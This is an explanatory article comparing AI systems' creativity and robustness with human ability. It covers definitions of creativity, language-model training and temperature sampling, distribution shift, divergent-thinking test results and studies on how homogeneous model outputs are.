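# Creativity and robustness in current AI systems, and how they compare with human ability

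## What do "creativity" and "robustness" mean when applied to AI systems?

Most psychologists use "creativity" to mean the production of something both new and valuable. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions differ from those it learned from. Researchers measure both in artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as the language models behind chatbots, programs that recognise images, and agents and robots that act over many steps. They often give people the same tasks to compare the systems with human ability. Each word covers several abilities, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

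### New and valuable

The usual reference for the two-part definition is "The Standard Definition of Creativity", a 2012 article by the psychologists Runco and Jaeger. It is still the most cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (2026). Psychologists word the second part as useful, effective or appropriate to the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that most of them include it because a meaningless string of letters can be new, but nobody would call it creative. The value needn't be moral. The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that a creative thing only has to be good of its kind, so a method of torture could qualify. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop the value condition entirely and judge creativity by how the thing came about.

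The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creativity, for "psychological") from ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before (H-creativity, for "historical"). Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but it is new to the girl, so Boden would call her creative. Boden allows that we might reasonably withhold the credit if an adult had been coaxing the girl towards non-literal ways of speaking and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. The same doubt arises when a user's prompt to an AI system already contains half of the idea.

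Boden also requires that a creative idea be surprising, and she distinguishes three ways to produce one. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. The second is to explore an existing style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens did this when he piled up adjectives to describe Scrooge, which English grammar had always permitted. The third is to transform the space by changing its rules, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music have a home key, and as Lobachevsky did when he dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

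A string of forty random letters is almost certainly new, because there are about 4 × 10^56 such strings. It is worthless as a poem but excellent as a password, and as a password it is both new and fit for its purpose. Read literally, the standard definition of creativity therefore covers it, which seems wrong. Cases like this make it tempting to add a further condition, such as surprise or intention.

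It is less clear whether a competent pastiche is creative. David Cope's program "Emmy" composes music reminiscent of Bach, Mozart or Stravinsky. The music is new and people may enjoy it, so it meets both conditions. Boden classes the program as an explorer, and other people developed the styles it explores. She thinks we should ask how creative something is and in which ways, not whether it is creative. On that approach, the pastiche is modestly creative.

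Suppose a person or a program finds an unexpected proof of a mathematical statement. The proof might combine results from two distant fields, push a known technique further than anyone expected, or depend on a new concept that changes what mathematicians can state at all. Part of its value is unusually easy to establish, because other mathematicians can check whether it is correct, though whether it matters is harder to say. Its novelty is also hard to establish. Calling the proof H-creative requires a search of the literature, and calling it P-creative requires knowing what its maker had already come across. Boden can stipulate that the girl hadn't read *Macbeth*, but we can't make a similar assumption about a system that learned from a large part of the web. Outsiders often can't check either, because the companies behind closed models don't disclose the details of training, as *Speech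 and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out.

### How a language model learns and writes

In the strict sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, with a vocabulary of four words, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the passage, computes new probabilities and picks again.

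The probabilities come from pretraining. The training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the numbers inside the network (its parameters) to make the token that came next more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, has 405 billion parameters and learned from over 15 trillion tokens. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives about 2.53. Training lowers the average penalty, and the model picks up grammar, facts and some arithmetic because these help it predict text.

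Three further stages, together called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by a person or another model, and make the chosen kind more probable. In the last stage, they give it problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles, and reward correct solutions. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training accounts for a growing share of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

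There remains the matter of how to pick each token. The software could always take the most probable one, a method called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as generic and often repetitive. It could instead draw at random according to the probabilities. The trouble then is that a vocabulary contains a great many improbable tokens, and together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. The usual compromise is to adjust the odds with a number called the temperature, written τ. The model first computes a raw score u for each token. The software divides every score by τ and converts the results into probabilities:

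p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In the example the raw scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Different temperatures turn them into these probabilities:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A low temperature brings the system close to greedy decoding, and a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely. Nucleus sampling, another common method, draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, illustrates the choice of method with the words "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling with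 a remark about the city's stunning architecture.

Temperature controls novelty at most, though people sometimes treat it as a control for creativity. Raising it makes unusual tokens more frequent but never changes how tokens rank by probability, so "that" is the least probable word in every row of the table. Raising it also adds no check on whether the unusual text is any good. At a high enough temperature, the output approaches the random string.

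### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a supermarket installs a camera system that identifies the fruit a customer puts on the checkout scale. The system learned from photographs that staff took in one shop over one summer. They show many peaches, few clementines, and white ceiling lights. The system's training distribution is the range of cases in those photographs and how often each one appears.

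Distribution shift is any difference between the training cases and the ones the camera records now. If the chain installs the same system in a shop with yellow lights, the pictures change but the right answers stay the same (covariate shift). In December the mix of fruit changes, because clementines outsell peaches (label shift). If the chain then gives a certain banana a new product code, the right answer for the same picture changes (concept shift). A customer may also buy a dragon fruit, which the system has no name for. Researchers call cases outside the training distribution out-of-distribution.

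A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change by a tester, such as dimming a photograph of a banana by a third or putting the banana in a thin plastic bag. It is still a banana, so the tester still knows the right answer. The change must leave the fruit recognizable, because no one could name it in a photograph dimmed to black, and we would learn nothing from a failure.

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make the system fail. A customer who wants mangoes at the price of potatoes might print a patterned sticker, test it on the camera, and keep altering it until the screen reads "potato". The cashier might see only a sticker. Good results with plastic bags don't offer much protection against this customer, who is deliberately searching for the system's weaknesses.

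These definitions all take the system's training data as the reference point, which causes a problem when comparing systems with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out that humans have no finite, controlled training distribution. The cashier, for example, has seen bananas in all sorts of light since childhood, so she is already used to the yellow lamps that are new to the camera. The paper proposes grading altered images by how far human accuracy falls below its level on unaltered ones. This puts people and machines on a common scale of difficulty, but the scale measures what people find hard rather than how unfamiliar an image is to the machine.

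The simplest way to put a number on robustness is the relative drop, 100(C − P)/C, where C is the score on the original cases and P the score on the changed ones. Say the camera names 90% of loose fruit correctly and 72% of fruit in plastic bags. Its relative drop is 100(90 − 72)/90, or 20%. If cashiers go from 98% to 96%, theirs is about 2%. (All the checkout figures here are invented.)

This formula can be misleading. A worse camera that falls from 60% to 45% loses fewer percentage points than the first one, 15 against 18, but has a larger relative drop, 25%. If the camera only has to choose between "ripe" and "unripe", and the two are equally common, blind guessing scores 50%, so a camera that falls from 90% to guessing has a relative drop of only about 44%. Near the top of the scale, a small relative drop can mean a large increase in errors. A fall from 99% to 98% is a relative drop of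 about 1%, but the number of errors doubles. The drop is therefore best read alongside both scores. Some vision researchers also use effective robustness, which compares a system's score on changed cases with the score predicted from its original result.

### Which people, and which gap

A claim that AI is above or below "human level" is unclear unless it specifies which humans. The average person is the easiest comparison to make and often the least demanding. A system that outscores 60 people in 100 still scores lower than the other 40. The average is the wrong standard for judging whether a system could replace a good novelist or an experienced cashier.

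*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes point creativity, the ability to give one far-reaching answer, from distributional creativity, the ability to give different answers on repeated attempts. One test asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the distance in meaning between them. The language models in the paper's comparison averaged 81.1 and people averaged 78.4. But GPT-5.4, the model with the highest score, included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Any one of those answers might look inventive, but a group of forty people would presumably not all have thought of quasars.

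The population problem also applies to robustness. If three cashiers each independently misname 10% of fruit, their majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If three copies of a camera system all misname the same 10% of fruit, their vote is still wrong 10% of the time. People's mistakes overlap too, so the real benefit of the cashiers' vote would be smaller. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't mean equal behaviour, and Xu and colleagues compare which images people and machines get wrong as well as how many.

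Comparisons also depend on which kind of success is measured. Average success is the usual measure, but worst-case success matters more when one kind of failure is especially serious. For example, a camera that is right 90% of the time overall might be wrong about every mango. Current general-purpose systems are uneven in roughly this way, on a larger scale. Heise online reports that they can excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects. A third measure is consistency, which means succeeding at the same task repeatedly. Suppose one system always solves the same 90% of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 90%, but over five attempts at each task, the first solves 90% of the tasks every time and the second only about 59% (0.9^5). This matters in practice for language models because they usually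 draw their words at random.

Creativity concerns unfamiliar outputs, while robustness concerns unfamiliar inputs. A system should give the same answer for forty photographs of bananas in different light, but it should probably not respond to forty requests for a short story with the same story. A setting that helps with the stories, such as a higher temperature, can make the answers about the bananas less consistent. A task can also require both creativity and robustness. For example, an unsolved mathematical problem may be unlike anything in the training data and may also need a method that nobody has used before.

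Whether an AI system's creativity or robustness is "genuine" depends partly on which of at least three meanings is intended. The first concerns the product: creativity is genuine if the thing made is new and valuable, and robustness is genuine if the system's score stays high when conditions change. The second concerns the process, and also requires the result to come about in the right way. A poem must not be copied, for example, and a camera system that inspects fruit must respond to the fruit and not to the colour of the tray beneath it. The third concerns the agent, and requires someone who meant to do it. Gaut denies that a person who knocks over some paints has been creative, even if the paints happen to spill into a beautiful and original picture. Runco has proposed adding authenticity and intentionality to the standard definition of creativity, and calls what AI systems produce "artificial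 creativity". *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), treats creativity as an ability and argues that it doesn't require conscious intention. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, considered whether computers could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question with no clear answer.

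## Do AI systems score as high as people on tests of creativity?

The best language models have matched or beaten the average person since 2023 on the quick creativity tests that psychologists use most, and some recent models score far higher. It is much less clear what the scores mean, because the tests were designed for people, and a program that nobody would call creative can get a top mark on at least one of them.

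### Three short tests

The Alternative Uses Test asks for as many unusual uses as possible for an ordinary object. For a brick, building a house is a typical answer, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*). The test measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different responses to an open question. Human raters usually have to score the answers, which is slow and depends on their taste. The test is also old and well known, so a chatbot may have learned good answers from the web.

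The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, or finding the one response that fits. People see three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cream, skate, water", the answer is "ice". In the experiment behind *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, people had 15 seconds for each puzzle.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is the test of ten dissimilar nouns on which GPT-5.4 kept writing "quasar". A program does the scoring. It looks up the embedding of each word, a list of numbers that represents the word in such a way that similar meanings lie close together. For each pair of words it computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if the words have nothing to do with each other. One minus the similarity is the distance, and the score is the average distance times 100:

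DAT = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of words that count. This is usually the first seven valid ones, which make 21 pairs.

Suppose someone writes "fork, spoon, justice", and the similarities (invented for this example) are 0.70 for fork and spoon, 0.10 for fork and justice, and 0.05 for spoon and justice. The distances are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, which average about 0.717, so the score is 71.7. If "glacier" replaces "spoon", with a similarity of 0.08 to fork and 0.06 to justice, the distances become 0.92, 0.90 and 0.94, and the score rises to 92. In a list of seven words, the same swap would add only about three points, because fork and spoon would be one of 21 pairs.

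### Word lists from 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, has the largest human sample. It compares DAT answers from 100,000 English speakers, balanced for age and sex, with lists from a range of models. Despite the recent publication date, the main analysis covers models from the GPT-4 period, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 and a small open model called Vicuna. On average, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people, Gemini Pro scored about the same, and the others scored lower. GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than the older GPT-4. With the temperature raised to 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

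The researchers also compared a larger set of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025, with the higher-scoring people in the sample. Several models scored above the overall human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still.

On a bell curve, the average of the top half lies near the 79th percentile of the whole group, so a model can fall short of it and still outscore most people, as GPT-4 did at its best setting. The comparison also favours the people a little. The researchers chose the top tenth using the same scores they then compared, so that group includes some people who happened to write an unusually good list, whereas each model's figure is an average over 500 lists, good and bad.

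More recent models do better. Among the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 91.2 when scored with GloVe, the embeddings the DAT normally uses. The people in their comparison averaged 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4's average would beat about 98% of those people. It would beat about 95% of the 26,585 people in the data of Zhuo and colleagues, who averaged 80.86. People in a smaller sample, in Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, averaged 76.95. The human averages in the last two samples differ by almost four points, which is more than the gap between people and the average model.

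Differences in instructions are another reason to be cautious about these percentages. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina told both people and GPT-4 not to use specialised vocabulary. Schapiro and colleagues did not include this rule in their prompt for the models, and GPT-5.4's most frequent word, "quasar", is arguably a technical term. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) warn in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that GloVe can inflate the scores of lists with rare words. Some of the newest models' lead may therefore come from words that a person following the rules would have avoided.

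Larger models score higher on the DAT, up to a point. Zhuo and colleagues gave the test to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, 700 times each, and found that the gains shrank with size. The curve they fitted peaks at around 95 billion parameters and then declines. They estimated the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the gains still shrank when they left those models out. Scores also differed between model families. At equal size, the fitted score for Mistral's models is more than 12 points above the one for Qwen's.

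The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher when told to vary the etymology of their words, and lower when told to rely on opposites, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning by this measure. In another large comparison of people and models, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi told models to take on the personas of distinguished creative people. A score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and temperature, and a different prompt might have put the same model on the other side of the human average.

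Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna write haikus, film synopses and flash fiction. They scored each text by the average distance in meaning between its words, using embeddings that take the surrounding sentence into account. They compared the models' haikus and synopses with human ones, which scored higher. But the human writers probably had more practice than the general public, so this isn't equivalent to the word-list comparison with 100,000 people. The human haikus also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject, than most of the models' did, which may have raised their scores. A dull text can still score well on this measure, so readers would have to judge literary quality.

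### Thirteen tasks and human judges

Most studies use a single type of task, and their results disagree. *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 earlier studies in a table. In one, people scored higher than GPT-3 for originality on the Alternative Uses Test. In another, people and chatbots tied on average, and in several, GPT-4 scored higher than people.

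Their own study used 13 tasks. The human participants were 467 applicants to a master's programme in China, who took the tasks as part of their admission exam and so had good reason to try hard. The tasks included explaining how to pick fruit from a tall tree on a desert island, suggesting how to reuse a bicycle pedal, and writing a story that connected six emojis. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and as far as they knew no answers existed online. Between April and June 2023, they gave the same tasks, in Chinese, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and two Chinese models, Qwen and SparkDesk. Human judges rated the answers without being told who or what had written them.

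Claude and GPT-4 came out at the 52nd percentile of the applicants, averaged over all the tasks. In other words, the best models of mid-2023 were about as good as the middle applicant. GPT-3.5 was at the 37th percentile. The average hides a large difference between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Average percentile of the five models |
|---|---|
| Problem solving | 59th |
| Divergent thinking | 55th |
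| Creative writing | 25th |

The models also produced many more ideas. On the desert island tasks, they gave an average of 8.85 valid ideas per answer, compared with 3.68 for people, who had five minutes.

One weakness of the study is that separate panels judged the human and AI answers. Five raters scored the human answers in one round, and another five scored the answers from GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and SparkDesk in a second round. Both panels rated a first batch of GPT-3.5 answers, which gives some basis for comparing the panels, but a difference of a few percentile points could still come from one being stricter than the other.

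The study is best known for its claim that ten answers from one model are as good as those from a group of 8 to 10 people. The researchers pooled ten answers from a model with the answers of N randomly chosen people, selected the ten best, and found the N at which half of those came from the people. N was 10 for GPT-4 and Claude, and 8 for GPT-3.5.

At N = 10, however, each side has put in ten answers. The result means that one answer from GPT-4 was about as likely to reach the top as one from an applicant, which fits with the 52nd percentile. The practical point still stands, because asking a model ten times is much cheaper than assembling ten people. Beyond ten answers, it took roughly two more answers from the models to match each additional person, and in creative writing even seven weren't enough.

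People did better when the researchers pooled all the answers. About two thirds of the top answers were human, although for most tasks the pool held only about 230 human answers against up to 250 from the models. A plausible explanation is that the human answers varied more. If two groups have the same average, the one with the wider spread will have more of the very best answers (and more of the worst). Writing a story around three keywords was an exception. Models, mainly GPT-4, wrote 79% of the top answers for that task.

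### What a high score predicts

A ten-word list is only interesting if scores on it are related to other creative work, and for people the evidence of this is fairly thin. Schapiro and colleagues trace the chain of studies behind the DAT. Scores on it correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Test at about 0.32 to 0.51, and those in turn correlate with people's self-reported creative achievements at about 0.17 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.2 means one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, which is too little to predict who will succeed in creative work.

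The link might be even weaker for models, because a model could produce a good list in a way that has little to do with creativity. To show how little a high score requires, Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple greedy algorithm. It starts with a random noun from a vocabulary of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun that is least similar on average to those already on the list, until it has ten. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the models. The human score uses GloVe embeddings alone, while the other two are averaged over three sets of embeddings, so comparisons with the human score are approximate.

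The algorithm's high score doesn't mean that the models cheat. The algorithm can look up every distance in a table and a language model can't, which is why Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues consider the models' scores a nontrivial result. Similarly, an arithmetic test is a useful measure of a child's ability even though a calculator would score higher. But the algorithm does show that a high score alone isn't enough to establish a general ability to connect remote ideas. A model might instead have memorised a list of distant words, which we wouldn't expect to help it with a story or an invention.

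Some models do seem to be repeating a fixed list of words. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning. The tuning raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 answers from 296 to 97. The extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. After tuning, it used only 13 different words across all 40 answers and included "basket" in every one, yet its score rose from 82 to 84.

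The researchers then asked whether the tests predict how models do on larger creative tasks. They collected existing results on seven benchmarks, which cover creative writing, research ideas, the variety of a model's answers, and the combination of unrelated concepts (a benchmark called Kombine). More capable models tend to do better at nearly everything, so it is not enough to check whether models with high DAT scores also write better stories. A model's rank for creative writing on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, correlates at 0.87 with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam of knowledge and reasoning. A test unrelated to creativity could therefore predict that ranking well just by picking out the stronger models.

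To separate the two, the researchers predicted each model's writing score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the creativity test with the difference. For example, if a model's predicted writing score is 1,400 and it gets 1,450, general capability doesn't explain the extra 50 points, and a real test of creativity should predict them. If X is the score on the creativity test, Y the actual writing score and Ŷ the predicted one, the test's validity is the correlation r(X, Y) and its specificity is r(X, Y − Ŷ).

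The table gives both figures for the three writing benchmarks. On EQ-Bench and Mazur the judges are themselves language models.

| Test | Chatbot Arena, plain / adjusted | EQ-Bench, plain / adjusted | Mazur, plain / adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.28 |

All the correlations are statistically significant before the adjustment. After it, all the DAT correlations remain significant, but none of those for the Remote Associates Test do. This suggests that the Remote Associates Test mostly measures a model's general capability, which makes some sense for a puzzle with one right answer.

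An adjusted figure of 0.39 is better than it looks because the highest possible score is well below 1. If a benchmark correlates with general capability at R, even a test that matched the benchmark perfectly would have a specificity of only √(1 − R²). For Chatbot Arena, that maximum is about 0.49, because general capability already explains most of the variation in the ranking.

The DAT was the best predictor of creative writing, which is a little surprising given how easily an algorithm can get a high score on it. But the finding depends on the choice of embeddings. The figures in the table average three sets, and with GloVe alone, the adjusted link is significant on only one of the three benchmarks. Language models were also the judges on two of the benchmarks, so part of what the DAT predicts may be how other models rate writing.

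None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers are when it gets the same open-ended prompt repeatedly. This includes the DAT, even though it asks for variety within a list. Schapiro and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can have point creativity without distributional creativity, or the reverse, and call the pattern "jagged" creativity. However, they had variety scores for only 21 to 27 models, so only a strong correlation would be statistically significant. The DAT's raw correlation with one of the two variety benchmarks was 0.30, which could reflect a modest link or chance.

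### Adding a cue

The DAT covers only half of the standard definition of creativity, because it rewards words for being far apart in meaning but not for being useful. Random words can therefore score well. Nakajima and colleagues drew ten random nouns from a dictionary database 500 times and scored the lists with SBERT, whose embeddings are less sensitive to rare words than GloVe's. None of the 15 models they tested beat the random nouns at any temperature. Most families of models also scored higher when the prompt told them to maximise their DAT score.

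Their remedy is the conditional DAT, which adds a cue word. The ten nouns must still be as different from each other as possible, but each must also relate to the cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words such as "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". To score a model, a program first checks that its words are, on average, significantly closer to their cues than random nouns are. If the model passes, its score is the average distance between its words, as in the ordinary DAT.

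The cue changes the models' ranking. Smaller, cheaper models generally got the highest scores, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue and produced less varied lists. Schapiro and colleagues also ran the conditional test, and GPT-5.4, which ranked first among the models on the ordinary DAT, scored 68.6, below GPT-3.5-turbo's 72.7. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe also makes their answers more predictable, but they stress that they haven't tested this.

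Every model passed the check against random nouns, so the ranking depended only on distance. A model that barely sticks to the cue can therefore outrank one that sticks to it closely. GPT-5.4's words had an average similarity to the cue of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5-turbo's. Giving more weight to fit might well put GPT-5.4 first again, so it would be hasty to conclude that small models are more creative.

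The conditional test doesn't have a good human baseline yet either. Nakajima and colleagues collected 99 lists from 11 colleagues and acquaintances, none of them a native speaker of English. The smaller models came closer to these people in the variety of their words, but the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. When Schapiro and colleagues compared the test with their seven benchmarks, it didn't significantly predict results on any of them, including the three for creative writing.

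## Are the ideas of AI systems as varied as those of many different people?

The ideas of AI systems are usually less varied than those of many different people. When researchers collect answers to the same open-ended prompt, answers from different language models tend to be more alike than answers from different people, and repeated answers from one model are even more alike. The size of the gap is hard to determine, partly because the best-known study included no human answers for comparison.

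Suppose a hundred bakers in one city each ask a chatbot to name their shop, and all of them get "The Golden Crust". Each baker may be pleased with the name, but the city has gained only one idea. If the bakers had asked a hundred friends instead, many of the names would have been worse, but they would have been far more varied. Variety also matters to a single baker who asks for ten suggestions, because near-identical names leave little to choose from.

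A single request can call for both variety and consistency. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to manage severe chronic pain. The reply should include a range of treatments, but the facts about drug interactions shouldn't vary.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and ran their main experiments on 100 of them. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another was for a short description of some iPhone cases. The researchers tested more than 70 models and discuss 25 in detail, including versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

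Similarity was measured as the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies but averaged 0.81, and their iPhone descriptions shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, but they come from the same company, so they are hardly independent.

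For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any answers would look uniform by that standard, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison is with two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

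They looked for such pairs in the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. One method grouped the answers' embeddings into clusters, and the other used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to label the main idea of each answer. By the first method, pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold. By the second, the typical similarity was 0.70, and 20% passed. A high similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

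Part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. The ratio is approximate because the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by one model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the similarity of unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

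### Time is a river

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers, 50 from each of 15 models, and had Claude Fable 5 list everything each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 answers, or 80.5%. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. There were 33 rarer comparisons, including a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle.

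These percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 answers offered a list of metaphors, a habit mostly confined to five of the models. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and 26 of the 37 comparisons vanished. The researchers summarise this with the effective number of ideas:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of idea i. Two equally common ideas give D = 2, and D falls towards 1 as one idea comes to dominate. D was 6.23 across all comparisons and 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers, so most of the apparent variety comes from the lists.

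If two users each draw a single-metaphor answer at random from this pool, both will get a river about 72% of the time (0.851²). But a user who draws ten will get at least one other metaphor about 80% of the time (1 − 0.851¹⁰), because the pool also has a long tail of less common answers. These may be harder to find for someone who uses only one chatbot, though the researchers didn't test whether each model has its own long tail.

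Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a group of people might well repeat it too. Neither team has human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but left out the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

### Comparisons that include people

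Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main statistical comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. The tests were the Alternative Uses Test, the Divergent Association Task (DAT) and Forward Flow, in which the test-taker writes a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. Scored individually, the models did as well as people or better, but their answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even after the researchers controlled for differences in the form of the answers. The models date from about 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the newest ones.

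*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and 23 openly available models answered each one 50 times. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models therefore closes only about half of the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people.

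They used the same embeddings as *Artificial Hivemind*. Their figure for humans, 0.657, is below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. This may be because models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, but the prompts and languages differ too much between the studies for a firm conclusion.

The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters to test this for repeated answers from one model, and the gap barely changed. They don't report the same test for answers from different models. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which lowers similarity without adding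 any ideas.

Mixing models doesn't always increase variety. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people and models on naming words that start with a given letter. The human participants produced 476 different words. Simulated groups that combined several models averaged 179, fewer than the 226 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone.

### Inventions from unrelated things

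Most of these comparisons measure variety without requiring that the answers be good. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Kombine benchmark, which gives credit for novelty only if the answer also works. The latest version of the paper covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 adults recruited online. Each item pairs two unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress.

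In the association task, the answer is a chain of true statements that connects the pair. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", its subject, Vincent van Gogh, and his painting *The Starry Night*. In the analogy task, the model has to find relationships that match in both things and base an invention on them. Claude Fable 5 matched the barnacles on a whale's skin with the dust mites in a mattress cover, and turned the vacuum cleaner into a "whale groomer drone". For a blend, the model has to find an abstract description that fits both things and fuse them into one new concept. Claude Opus 4.5 combined Adam Smith with bacteria to get a "market colony", whose members coordinate through local signals.

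| Task | Valid answers, average model | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

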